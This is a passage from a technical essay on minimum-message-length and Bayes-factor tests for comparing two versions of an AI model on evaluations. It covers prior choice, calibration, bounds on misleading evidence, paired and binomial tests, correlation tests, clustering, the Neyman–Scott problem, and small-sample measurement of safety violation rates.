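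In the 100-item example, replacing the default scale of 0.707 with 7.07 raises the odds for no change from 3.2:1 to about 30:1. The wider prior is unreasonable here because it implies typical changes of 300 percentage points, but reasonable analysts can also disagree about the prior's width by a factor of ten. One might expect real changes of around 3 points because most updates are minor, while another expects around 30 because the update involved extensive retraining. If two versions get identical scores on 2,000 items each, the first analyst, using a normal prior of that width, obtains odds of 2.4:1 for no change, and the second obtains 22:1.

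Narrowing the prior has less effect. In the 100-item example, no normal prior centered on zero can give odds above about 1.1 to 1 in favor of a change if the analyst treats the two sets of results as separate samples. Choosing the prior to suit the conclusion therefore helps a developer who wants to show no change much more than one who wants to show a change.

More data do not remove this dependence on the prior. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, warn that priors influence a Bayes factor even when the data are highly informative. In a message-length comparison, the prior density contributes the same number of nits however many items there are. If there is a real change, the improvement in fit grows with the number of items and soon outweighs that contribution, as with the 34 nits that Moonshot's percentages would yield on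 2,000 tasks. The prior can still determine the result when the change is small or absent.

### Odds that come true

Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof that supports treating a Bayes factor as calibrated evidence. Each possible data set for which the Bayes factor equals some number *c* is *c* times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so the same is true of all such data sets together. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, an analyst who states odds of *c* to 1 will therefore be right *c* times as often as wrong. The proof still holds if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop, provided that the prior does not depend on the stopping rule.

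An analyst can check by simulation whether a computer program delivers these odds. Schad and Modrák (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, used a method called simulation-based calibration. For a message-length test, it would run as follows:

1. Choose "change" or "no change" at random, using the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses.
2. If the choice is "change", draw an effect size from the prior.
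3. Simulate both versions' results from the model.
4. Compute the two codelengths and convert their difference into a posterior probability of a change.

Over many repetitions, the average posterior probability should equal the prior probability. If a change has a prior probability of 20% but the average posterior probability is 30%, the program exaggerates the evidence for change.

The second step is complicated for the message-length t-test because the test also needs a mean and a standard deviation. Its right Haar prior spreads them over an infinite range, so a computer cannot draw from it. Schad and Modrák avoided one popular software package partly because its priors have this property. For the message-length t-test, the analyst can fix the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 in every simulation, because the result depends on the data only through *t*, and the distribution of *t*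 depends only on the effect size and the number of items. Hendriksen and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem, that a Bayes factor with a right Haar prior is calibrated for every value of the mean and standard deviation separately.

With even prior odds, the default prior and 100 items per version, the gap of 0.126 nits implies that the average posterior probability of a change should be about 49% instead of 50%. Schad and colleagues describe the method with 500 simulations, but with that many, the error in the average could be as large as 2 percentage points, enough to hide the discrepancy. The message-length t-test takes so little computation that an analyst could run 100,000 simulations.

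The check is more useful for complicated models, where software has to approximate the Bayes factor. Schad and Modrák applied it to three experimental designs from psychology, in which each person, and in two designs each item, contributed many results. Their software estimated the Bayes factors by bridge sampling, which uses random draws from the posterior distribution. The software issued a warning in 20% of the simulations for one design, 3% for another and 37% for the most complex. Many of the Bayes factors with a warning were biased, while those without one were generally accurate, though the results for one effect in the most complex design were unclear. A developer who compares versions with a hierarchical model also risks getting biased Bayes factors.

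A calibrated test must pass the check, but a miscalibrated one can pass too, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Schad and Modrák therefore also drew reliability diagrams, which compare each stated probability with how often the hypothesis was true. Passing both checks still doesn't show that a test is useful, since with even prior odds, a program that ignored the data and always returned 50% would pass them.

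Simulation-based calibration also assumes that the prior is correct, because it draws the simulated changes from that prior. Hendriksen and colleagues point out that the guarantee has limited practical value when the prior is only a convenient default. The following new calculation shows how much a mismatched prior can matter. Suppose an analyst compares two versions on 100 items each, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.707. Half of all updates change nothing, and the real changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 9 percentage points in the running example.

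| Odds that the analyst states | Odds that are correct for these updates |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1 for no change | 1.7 to 1 for no change |
| 3 to 1 for no change | 1.2 to 1 for no change |
| Even | 1.8 to 1 for a change |
| 10 to 1 for a change | 8.8 to 1 for a change |

Because the analyst's prior is too wide, evidence for no change is much weaker than it appears, while strong evidence for a change is only slightly weaker. Overstating the evidence for no change is the more dangerous error when a developer wants to show that an update left a safety behavior intact. A prior based on the measured effects of many past updates would correct this, but few developers have published enough results for anyone else to build one.

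### A bound on misleading evidence

The bound on misleading evidence requires no assumption about how large real changes are, because it follows from a limit on how many short codewords a code can have. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, a version has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly. All 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of right and wrong answers are then equally likely, and sending one bit per item takes 100 bits. In any code that a receiver can decode without separators between messages, at most 2⁹⁰ strings can have codewords of 90 bits or fewer. The chance of saving 10 bits or more by luck is therefore at most 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, whatever code the analyst chose beforehand.

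Suppose a code gives data *y* a length of *L*(*y*) nits, and let *P*(*y*) be the probability of the data under a fixed null hypothesis. The odds that the code gives against the null hypothesis are *e*^(−*L*(*y*))/*P*(*y*). When the null hypothesis is true, the average of these odds is their sum over all possible data, weighted by *P*(*y*). *P*(*y*) cancels, which leaves the sum of *e*^(−*L*(*y*)), and that sum is at most 1 for any code. The odds are never negative, so by Markov's inequality they have a probability of at most 1/*k* of reaching *k* or more when the null hypothesis is true.

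The odds are therefore an e-value, the measure of evidence behind the betting tests described earlier. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) gives the same result for Bayes factors against a single fixed null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, a saving of at least 2.3 nits, or odds of at least 10 to 1, occurs at most 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% requires odds of 20 to 1, or 3.0 nits.

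Under the null hypothesis, the two versions have equal means, but the shared mean and the standard deviation are unknown. Grünwald and colleagues explain that averaging over these unknowns usually breaks the guarantee. The bound then holds on average over their prior but may fail for their true values. Hendriksen and colleagues call such a guarantee "semi-frequentist". They think it may be enough for exploratory work, but that most researchers would want more when money or health is at stake. A decision to release a model surely belongs in the second category.

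The right Haar prior restores the full guarantee for the t-test. Multiplying every score by 100 or adding 5 points to every score does not change *t*, so its distribution under the null hypothesis is the same for every mean and standard deviation. With a right Haar prior, the Bayes factor equals the ratio of the probabilities of *t* under the two hypotheses. It no longer depends on the unknown mean and standard deviation, so the null is in effect a single fixed hypothesis. Hendriksen and colleagues list the two-sample t-test among the cases their theorems cover.

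Pérez-Ortiz, Lardy and colleagues (2022) proved in *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime-Valid Testing* that, for a specified effect size, this Bayes factor has the highest guaranteed rate of growth of any e-value, on a logarithmic scale, when the change is real. They also showed that the bound still holds if an evaluator looks at the results after every item, provided the stopping rule depends only on quantities that stay the same when the scores are shifted or rescaled. An evaluator can therefore stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but the result doesn't cover stopping when the average score passes 80%, because that rule depends on the raw scores.

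Makalic and Schmidt chose the right-Haar prior so that the units of measurement would not matter, and their test's guarantee is a side effect of that choice. The test's odds for a change are about 12% lower than the Bayes factor, which makes it slightly safer than the bound requires. The guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes normally distributed scores and because MML87 approximates codelengths in a way that can fail in very small samples, where the results may stop behaving like true codelengths.

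In *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, a Bayesian response to this work, Bon and Robert (2024) consider it a major hindrance that most Haar priors are improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite. This is a reasonable worry in general, because an improper prior can make a Bayes factor arbitrary. It matters less in the t-test, where the arbitrary constant cancels. Bon and Robert also say the new theory better justifies using the same prior in both hypotheses.

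Their other objection affects how developers combine evidence. Suppose a developer tests an update on several batches of items and multiplies the odds from each, which is equivalent to adding up the nits saved. The product still obeys the bound, so the protection against false alarms remains. But it is no longer a Bayes factor and can't be interpreted as posterior odds, because each batch starts again from the original prior, as though the size of the change were different every time. Computing one pair of codelengths for all the results together keeps both the protection and the interpretation.

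The bound also requires stronger evidence than a conventional test does. Grünwald and colleagues worked through a test of whether a mean is zero, with a known standard deviation and a normal prior. With 100 observations, their formula requires the mean to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero before the odds reach 20 to 1, compared with 1.96 for a conventional test at the 0.05 level. They showed that a different prior can lower the requirement to about 2.7. An evaluator who will look at the results only once gains little from the extra strictness.

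Finally, the bound limits how often the test gives strong evidence for a change when there was none, but not how often it gives evidence for no change when the score has fallen by a particular amount. For example, if an update lowers the true score by 0.2 standard deviations (about 9 points) and each version answers 100 items, the message-length test with the default prior will favor no change by at least 3 to 1 nearly half the time.

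### Rival tests at the same false-alarm rate

The message-length test can have almost any false-alarm rate, so an analyst can compare its power fairly with another test's only after setting both to the same rate. When Campbell and Gustafson did this in simulations of equivalence tests, the methods performed almost identically. The Bayes factor threshold that held false claims of equivalence at 5% ranged from 4.0 to 196.2 across scenarios, rising with the sample size and the width of the prior.

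Once Campbell and Gustafson adjusted the threshold, the width of the prior had no visible effect on the results, because a wider prior multiplied all the Bayes factors by roughly the same amount and the new threshold canceled that change. They compared arguing for one school over another on the basis of such performance to "tilting at windmills".

For a given number of items and a prior centered on zero, the codelength difference in Makalic and Schmidt's message-length t-test depends only on the size of *t*, and a larger *t* always favors a change more strongly. Any threshold in nits is therefore also a threshold on the size of *t*. At the same false-alarm rate, the message-length test and the ordinary t-test flag exactly the same updates, so they have the same power, even on a small evaluation.

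The remaining difference is that a frequentist keeps the same false-alarm rate at every sample size, while a Bayesian lets it change (Campbell and Gustafson). Schad and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by its consequences. The analyst assigns a value to each correct decision and a penalty to each mistake, then uses the simulations that checked the odds to find the threshold with the best average result. If scores are normally distributed, a developer who always chooses the hypothesis with the shorter message accepts a false-alarm rate of about 6% on a 50-item test of a dangerous capability and about 0.5% on a 5,000-item test of general knowledge.

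## When both versions answer the same items

Makalic and Schmidt's message-length t-test compares two separate groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who did not. Two versions of a model usually answer the same items, so their results come in pairs. Makalic and Schmidt derive only the two-sample form of the test, although they introduce it by noting that a search for "paired t-tests" finds about 12,000 medical articles since 1990.

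In that form, the standard deviation σ reflects everything that makes results differ, including item difficulty. An item that both versions fail is no evidence about which is better, but it still contributes to σ and makes a real change harder to detect.

In the 100-item example, the old version got 80 items right and the new version got 72, with 11 items lost and 3 gained. Telling a colleague which items the new version got right takes about 86 bits if the colleague has no other information. It takes about 58 bits if they already have the old version's results, because the new version got right 86% of the items that the old one did and only 15% of the others. Stating two success rates instead of one adds about 3 bits. By the minimum message length standard, a code that ignores the pairing is therefore about 24 bits longer than necessary, whether or not the score changed.

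### How much pairing helps

For two versions *A* and *B*, the variance of the difference on an item is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The two-sample test leaves out the covariance between the two versions' results. If their variances are equal and their correlation is ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. In the example, the variances are 0.160 and 0.202 and the covariance is 0.114 (a correlation of 0.63), so pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.362 to 0.134. An analyst who ignored the pairing would need 2.7 times as many items to get the same precision.

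For right-or-wrong items, Kübler and colleagues simplify the variance to *f* − δ², where *f* is the share of items that are discordant and δ is the fall in the score. Here that is 0.14 − 0.0064. When the true scores are equal, the variance is *f*. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for a model with a score near 50% and 10% of items discordant.

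The gain from pairing depends on how similar the two versions are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and gives a rule of thumb that, on many evaluations, the variance of the paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's results. That implies a correlation of about 0.5. Versions of one model can be much more highly correlated. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.3% of the results changed, a correlation of about 0.97. For the variant with 8-bit weights and activations (FP8), 8.7% changed, a correlation of about 0.82.

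### Two paired message-length tests

Both of the tests below are new applications of the MML87 formula. One assumes that the item-by-item differences follow a normal distribution. Under the null hypothesis their mean is zero, and the message has to state only their standard deviation. To allow for a change, the message also states an effect size δ, which here is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With the same kind of prior on the standard deviation as in the two-sample test, and a prior density *h* on δ, the formula gives very nearly

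*I*₁ − *I*₀ ≈ ½ ln *n* − 0.78 − ln *h*(δ) − (*n*/2) ln(1 + *t*²/(*n* − 1)),

where *t* is the ordinary paired t statistic. In the example *t* is 2.18, compared with 1.32 for separate samples. Suppose that the prior on δ is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Allowing for a change then shortens the detail by 2.34 nits and lengthens the assertion by 2.46, so the odds are almost even. The default Cauchy prior from the earlier calculation, with a scale of 0.707, gives nearly the same result.

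The other test compares only how the 14 discordant items are encoded. Both messages begin by identifying these items and giving the results on the other 86, which takes the same number of nits in each. They then encode which version won each discordant item. Under the null hypothesis, each is a fair coin toss, so the 14 outcomes take 14 ln 2, or 9.70 nits. If the scores changed, the old version wins with some other probability θ. With a uniform prior on θ, MML87 estimates it as 11.5/15, or 0.77. Stating that value takes 1.44 nits and encoding the outcomes takes 7.29, for a total of 8.73. The message that allows for a change is 0.98 nits shorter, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1. The exact Bayes factor is 3.0.

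The table compares these results with the two-sample test. Both normal models use the unit normal prior on their own effect size.

| Test on the 100-item example | Better fit, in nits | Stating the change, in nits | Net | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample, normal | −0.88 | +2.10 | +1.22 | 3.4 to 1 for no change |
| Paired, normal | −2.34 | +2.46 | +0.12 | 1.1 to 1 for no change |
| Paired, binomial | −2.42 | +1.44 | −0.98 | 2.7 to 1 for a change |

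### Why the same data give three answers

The two-sample test assumes more noise than the other two. It gives the 8-point fall a standard error of 6.0 points instead of 3.7, so allowing for a change improves the fit by less than half as much.

The paired tests give similar fits but use different priors. Two versions that disagree on 14 items out of 100 cannot differ by more than 14 points, so a uniform prior on θ is a uniform prior on changes between −14 and 14 points. The unit normal prior has a standard deviation of 37 points, which makes a change of 8 points much less probable, so stating it takes a longer message. If the analyst gives the normal model a prior with the same spread as the binomial one, about 8 points, the result is 1.0 nits in favor of a change, or 2.7 to 1. With that prior, the two-sample test is about even. MML87 is less reliable for these two figures because the prior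 is narrower than the rounding cell, but the exact Bayes factors are close to them, at 2.9 and 1.05.

Pairing and the choice of prior therefore matter about equally here. None of the three results is strong evidence, but an analyst who reported only the published test would tell a developer that the data favour no change, while a more suitable model favours a change.

For right-or-wrong items, the binomial test is the better of the two paired tests because its prior adapts to how often the versions disagree and its codelengths come from a usable code. The normal model has no usable code for these data. Under the null hypothesis, it gives a difference of exactly zero a density of 1.07, which implies a codeword of negative length for each of the 86 items on which the versions agree. The difference between its two codelengths is still a reasonable approximation, but neither length can be interpreted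 on its own. The normal model suits graded scores, where simply counting wins and losses would discard information.

A developer who cares only about losses can spread the prior over values of θ from 0.5 to 1. This doubles the prior density and raises the odds in favor of a loss to 5.3 to 1. The developer has to make that choice before seeing which way the score moved.

### False alarms from the binomial test

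With 14 discordant items, the message that allows for a change is shorter if the split is 11 to 3 or more uneven. When the true scores are equal, this happens 5.7% of the time. Requiring that message to be at least 2.3 nits shorter moves the cutoff to 12 to 2 and lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.3%. For 14 discordant items, the two rules happen to have the same cutoffs as the mid-p and exact forms of McNemar's test, respectively, at the 0.05 threshold.

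The agreement does not last, because stating θ takes more nits as discordant items accumulate. If the test selects the hypothesis with the shorter message, the false-alarm rate falls to 3.5% with 100 discordant items and about 0.9% with 1,000.

The bound on misleading evidence applies more securely to this test than to the t-test, because the null hypothesis fixes θ at one half and has no unknown mean or standard deviation. The 14 discordant items can split in 15 ways, and the sum of *e*^(−codelength) over all 15 is 0.89. Since the sum is below 1, a real code could have these lengths, and odds of *k* to 1 for a change will occur at most one time in *k* when the true scores are equal. This bound doesn't require scores to be normally distributed.

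Kübler and colleagues' results for compressed models allow the binomial code to be tried on real comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-bit cache, the code favors a change by 4.9 nits, or about 130 to 1, in a new calculation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the same cache, McNemar's test detected a drop of 0.3 points, but the binomial code favors no change by 1.3 nits, or 3.8 to 1.

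The uniform prior explains much of that disagreement. It treats a version that loses 95% of the discordant items as just as plausible as one that loses 52%. Among the five compressed Llama variants in the earlier table, the original model's share of the discordant items ranged only from 50% to 57%. With a normal prior on θ whose standard deviation is 4 percentage points, typical of those variants, the larger model's result gives a Bayes factor of about 2 in favor of a change. The 0.3-point drop is therefore ambiguous, and no reasonable prior makes it strong evidence of damage.

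### The correlation test

A test of average scores cannot detect an update that improves a model on some items and worsens it equally on others. Makalic and Schmidt also derived a message-length test for a correlation, which an analyst could use to detect such an update. It assumes that each pair of results comes from a bivariate normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve with two means, two standard deviations and a correlation ρ. Under the null hypothesis, ρ equals a value ρ₀ that the analyst chooses, and the message includes the other four parameters. Under the alternative, the message also includes ρ, which has a uniform prior.

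The estimate of ρ that minimizes the codelength is

ρ̂ = [*n* + 2 − √((*n* + 2)² − 12*r*²(*n* − 1))]/(6*r*) ≈ *r*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 2),

where *r* is the ordinary sample correlation. The estimate is always closer to zero than *r*. With 15 pairs, a sample correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.43, but with 100 pairs, 0.63 becomes 0.62. In simulations with 20 pairs, Makalic and Schmidt found that this estimate had a smaller average squared error than maximum likelihood when the true correlation was between −0.64 and 0.64.

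They also simulated how often the test rejects various null hypotheses. The table compares some of their results with those of Fisher's z, the standard frequentist test.

| Null correlation | True correlation | Pairs | Rejected by message length | Rejected by Fisher's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 | 51% | 56% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 79% | 82% |
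| 0.7 | 0.5 | 15 | 26% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 30 | 35% | 40% |

The published table appears to contain misprints. One label gives the null correlation as −0.50 in a group of rows where it is clearly −0.30, because the rejection rates there fall to about 5% when the true correlation is −0.30. For a null of 0, a true correlation of 0.5 and 30 pairs, the table lists rejection rates of only 5% or 6% for three rival tests, the same figures as in the row for a true correlation of 0. The misprints do not affect the message-length column.

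That column seems to include a correction that Makalic and Schmidt mention only for the t-test. Their formulas, with a uniform prior from −1 to 1, reproduce the false-alarm rates of 5.1% and 3.7% if a message must be shorter by about half a nit to win. If any difference in length were enough, the rates would be about 10% with 15 pairs and 7% with 30.

They give no false-alarm rate for a null of 0.7, the case closest to a comparison of two versions. The same reconstruction puts it at about 4% with 15 pairs and 2.4% with 30. Most of these false alarms occur when the sample correlation is too low, whereas Fisher's z gives about as many for low correlations as for high ones. With 15 pairs, the message-length test can therefore detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.5 more often than Fisher's z while giving fewer false alarms. A developer checking whether an update has disturbed a model's behavior needs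 to detect this kind of drop.

### Choosing the null correlation

When comparing versions, the sensible null is the correlation between two runs of the old version. If the new version's correlation with the old one is clearly lower than that, the two versions are solving different items. The usual null of zero correlation is useless here because any two competent models fail some of the same items, so an analyst with enough items will always reject it. A null of 1 is no better, because a model that answers with some randomness does not agree perfectly with itself.

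Suppose that in the 100-item example, two runs of the old version each scored 80% and disagreed on 10 items, giving a correlation of 0.69. The correlation between the old and new versions is 0.63, and the test favors no difference between the two correlations by 2.2 nits, or about 9 to 1. The data thus give some reason to think the score fell, but none to think the pattern of successes changed.

The correlation test and a test of the average detect different kinds of change. If an update lowered every graded score by 10 points, the average would fall but the correlation would stay the same. An analyst who wants to detect both kinds could compute four codelengths, one for each combination of same or different average and same or different correlation, and choose the shortest.

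Even a correlation below the rerun baseline does not show that the model was damaged. Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no principled null hypothesis for the share of results that change, because harmless rounding errors change some of them. Their own figures support this, as repeating the same command changed 1.3% of the results and moving the model to an older chip changed 2.7% without lowering the score. With about 25,000 items, a comparison with the repeated command would flag the move to the older chip. The model would in fact be solving different items, but a developer could reasonably ignore that. The baseline should therefore include every kind of variation that the developer considers harmless. It also has sampling error, which the message-length test leaves out by treating ρ₀ as known.

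### Correlations between right and wrong answers

The bivariate normal model fits right-or-wrong results badly. When two versions have different scores, their results cannot be perfectly correlated. With scores of 80% and 72%, the highest possible correlation is 0.80, reached when the new version loses 8 items and gains none. In that case, an analyst who took a null of 0.97 from a repeated run would conclude that the pattern of successes had changed, when the new version had only become slightly worse. The observed correlation of 0.63 looks less low when compared with a maximum of 0.80 instead of 1.

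The bivariate normal model also exaggerates the evidence. Suppose two versions score 42% and 43% on a 100-item test and disagree on 9 items, which is roughly the FP8 case on a smaller scale. The bivariate normal test favors a change by about 41 nits when its null is the correlation of 0.973 from the repeated command. A binomial code for the number of changed results, with 1.3% as its null, gives about 7 nits. Both would convince most people here, but in a closer case the normal model could indicate strong evidence when there is almost none.

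One remedy is the paired Bayesian model described earlier. Its correlation is between hidden, normally distributed numbers instead of right and wrong answers, so the scores do not limit how high it can be. Another remedy is to run each version several times and use its average on each item, which is closer to normally distributed. The baseline must then compare averages over the same number of runs, since averaging alone raises the correlation.

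### Repeated runs

Averaging repeated runs also makes the paired tests of the score more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of items does. Without pairing or averaging, two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to reach the 0.05 threshold. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

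Another example there compares two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The paired normal test, with a unit normal prior and the number of items set to 500 in both calculations, gives odds of 6 to 1 for no difference before averaging and 16 to 1 for a difference afterwards.

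Counting each run as a new item distorts the result of the binomial code, just as it distorts a significance test. Suppose each version in the 100-item example gave the same answers in all five of its runs. An analyst who entered them as 500 items would have 55 losses and 15 gains, and the binomial code would favor a change by 9.9 nits, or nearly 20,000 to 1.

Minimum message length can catch the error if the comparison includes the hypothesis that the runs are dependent. A message that gives the results of the first run and states that the other four were identical would be much shorter than the analyst's, which encodes the repeats as if they were unrelated. The comparison would therefore reject that assumption immediately. The codelengths for "change" and "no change" alone don't reveal the problem, because the difference between them is only as reliable as the better of those two hypotheses.

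### Items that come in groups

Groups of related items, such as questions about one passage, cause a milder version of the same error. Mandujano Reyes simulated evaluations with 250 groups of related questions and found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was, on average, 1.4 times as large as the ordinary one with the weakest grouping and 2.1 times as large with the strongest.

Suppose the 100 items in the example form 20 groups of five, and the grouping raises the standard error of the paired difference by the smaller factor, 1.4. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each group and apply the paired normal test to the 20 averages. The t statistic drops from 2.18 to 1.56. With a prior of the same width in percentage points, the odds in favor of no change rise from 1.1:1 to 2.6:1. The binomial code doesn't account for groups. Halving its counts as a rough correction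 lowers its odds in favor of a change from 2.7:1 to about even.

A more complete message would include a parameter for how much the groups vary. For grouped items, Mandujano Reyes adds a group effect to the model of scores described earlier. This would do little for an MML comparison of two versions, because the group and item effects are the same for both and cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. If an update harms the Swahili questions in particular, the message needs another parameter for how much the update's effect varies between groups.

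That parameter cannot be negative, and with weak grouping its best estimate may be zero. Mandujano Reyes found that standard software fitted to weakly grouped right-or-wrong results could estimate the group and item variation as zero, which removes the grouping from the model without warning. It is also unclear how well MML87 works in this case, because Makalic and Schmidt's 2026 study of the formula leaves parameters at the edge of their range to future work. Averaging within groups avoids the problem but loses some power when the grouping does not matter.

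### The Neyman–Scott problem

Advocates of MML might reply that item difficulties are what their method handles best. They often cite a problem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948, in which there are many pairs of measurements, each pair has its own unknown mean, and all the measurements share an unknown variance σ². An evaluation has a similar structure if every item has its own difficulty and each of two versions answers it once.

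Maximum likelihood underestimates the variance σ² in this problem. It estimates each mean from only two measurements, and their average lies too close to both of them. The squared deviations within a pair add up to σ² on average, and dividing by the two measurements gives σ²/2. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) points out that collecting more pairs does not help, because every new pair brings a new unknown mean. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it approaches the wrong value however much data arrives. In a comparison of two versions, halving the estimated variance would inflate the t statistic by a factor of 1.4.

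Dowe and Wallace, in *Resolving the Neyman-Scott problem by Minimum Message Length*, reported that MML estimates σ correctly. The message must state each mean more precisely when σ is smaller, so with *M* pairs the assertion grows by *M* nits each time σ shrinks by a factor of *e*. This penalty on small values of σ offsets the bias of maximum likelihood. Dowe, in *MML, MDL, Minimum Encoding Length Inference*, lists the result as a demonstration of consistency and raises the conjecture that only MML and closely related Bayesian methods can, in general, be both consistent and independent of the scale used for a parameter.

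This success depends on the prior, however. *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016) analyzed strict MML without the usual approximations and disputed the general claim of consistency. If an analyst using MML87 measures the means in units of σ and gives them a wide prior on that scale, the range of plausible means shrinks with σ. The narrower range shortens the statement of each mean by exactly the length that the extra digits add. The penalty disappears, and the estimate of the variance is again about half the true value. Makalic and Schmidt proved a more general result for well-behaved models in 2026. If the prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, the prior and precision terms cancel, and the MML87 estimate is almost the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

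The message-length t-test already measures its effect in units of σ, which is harmless with a single effect. But an analyst who also measured 100 item difficulties in units of σ would double the apparent improvement in fit, from 2.3 nits to 4.7 in the running example, and turn even odds into roughly 10 to 1 in favor of a change. With a prior on difficulty in percentage points, the same analysis would give nearly the same result as the paired normal test.

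The theory behind MML87 gives no general protection either. Makalic and Schmidt's derivation requires the information about every parameter to grow without limit as data accumulate, but only two answers carry information about each item's difficulty, however many other items the evaluation contains.

Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, argued that the problem comes from an ill-defined statistical model and that maximum likelihood works once the model is recast. Dowe and Wallace themselves mention that removing the means before estimating σ solves the problem without MML.

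A paired comparison already removes each item's difficulty by subtracting one version's result from the other's, so neither the paired t-test nor the paired message-length test has to estimate it. For right-or-wrong answers, restricting the analysis to discordant items, which exactly one version gets right, has the same effect if each version's log-odds of success are its ability minus the item's difficulty. The probability that the old version was the one that succeeded then depends only on the difference in ability. The 11-to-3 split gives an estimated odds ratio of 3.7 between the versions. Maximum likelihood with a separate difficulty for every item would instead give the square of that ratio, 13.4.

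MML's treatment of the Neyman–Scott problem therefore adds little when both versions answer every item. It could be more useful when the versions answer sets of items that only partly overlap, since an analyst then has to estimate item difficulties to use all the data. Repeated runs would make the choice of method less important in that case too. With ten answers per item instead of two, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is 90% of the true value instead of half.

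## When scores are near their limits and items are few

Suppose a developer gives two versions of a model the same 50 requests for dangerous help. The old version refuses all 50, and the new version complies with three. A violation rate, the share of prompts on which a model does something it should have refused, is usually close to zero, and developers often measure it on small tests. Both conditions cause problems for the methods described so far, because a normal distribution describes the noise poorly when a score is close to 0% or 100%, and the MML87 formula is an approximation that assumes plenty of data.

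### What the limits do to a normal model

The noise in right-or-wrong results shrinks to zero as the true score approaches 0% or 100%. The standard deviation of a single item's result is 0.5 when the true score is 50%, 0.22 at 95%, 0.10 at 99% and zero at 100%.

According to Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% interval extends past 0% or 100% when the share of wrong answers (or of right answers, if there are fewer of those) is below 1/(1 + *n*/3.84), where *n* is the number of items. On any test with at least 14 items, a version with one, two or three wrong answers therefore gets an interval that includes impossible scores. For one violation in 50 prompts, the usual interval for the violation rate runs from −2% to 6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that included impossible scores, and others that had shrunk to a single point, in real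 results from a 20-question test of tool use.

The message-length t-test fails in a similar way. If both versions answer every item correctly, the estimated variance is zero in both messages. Both codelengths then contain the logarithm of zero, so the analyst can't compare them.

The prior on the effect size also fits badly near a limit. At a true score of 98%, a version can improve by at most 2 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, since the standard deviation is 14 points. The default Cauchy prior, with a scale of 0.707, puts about 44% of its probability on improvements larger than this, which are impossible. If the analyst moved that probability to possible changes, the message that allows for a change would be about half a nit shorter.

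Pairing helped a lot in the 100-item example, but it does nothing for the 50 prompts. The old version got the same result on every prompt, so its results cannot be correlated with the new version's, and the t statistic is 1.77 with or without pairing. In a new calculation, the two-sample message-length test with the default prior gives odds of 1.3 to 1 that nothing changed.

### Why safety measures suffer most

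A test of general knowledge usually produces dozens of wrong answers from each version, which is enough to estimate an error rate. A developer testing for dangerous compliance hopes to see no violations, but a version with a true violation rate of 2% will produce none on 50 prompts 36% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, 50 prompts without a violation rule out only rates above 5.8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 prompts without a violation.

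Measuring changes in percentage points can also hide their importance. If an update raises the violation rate from 0.5% to 2%, the model gives four times as many dangerous answers, but the score moves by only 1.5 points, which is within the margins of 2 and 5 points discussed earlier.

The three new violations in 50 prompts are weak evidence by most methods. All three discordant items go against the new version. The chance of that is 1 in 8 if nothing changed and 1 in 4 if a change made every split equally likely, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of a change. If an analyst instead treats the versions as separate samples and gives each violation rate a uniform prior from 0 to 100%, the odds are about 3 to 1 against a change. Most of that prior covers violation rates that nobody would expect from either version.

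Further runs of the old version can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose the developer runs it 20 times on each prompt and it never complies. Each of the three prompts now has 21 answers, one of which is a violation. If the versions behave identically and the runs are independent, each violation was equally likely to be any of the 21 answers, so the chance that all three came from the new version's single runs is 1 in 21³, or 1 in 9,261. Extra runs are most useful when the old version has no violations, because each additional clean run makes it less likely that the old version was already prone to them.

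### Where MML87 stops describing a real code

MML87 assumes a codebook with many small cells. In their 2026 derivation, Makalic and Schmidt also require the possible parameter values to form a closed, bounded range on which the Fisher information is finite. For a success rate, that range must exclude 0 and 1, where the Fisher information is infinite.

A handful of discordant items cannot meet these conditions. For *n* discordant items, of which the old version wins *b*, Makalic and Schmidt's binomial formula gives the outcomes a codelength of

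−(*b* + ½) ln θ − (*n* − *b* + ½) ln(1 − θ) + ½(1 + ln(*n*/12)),

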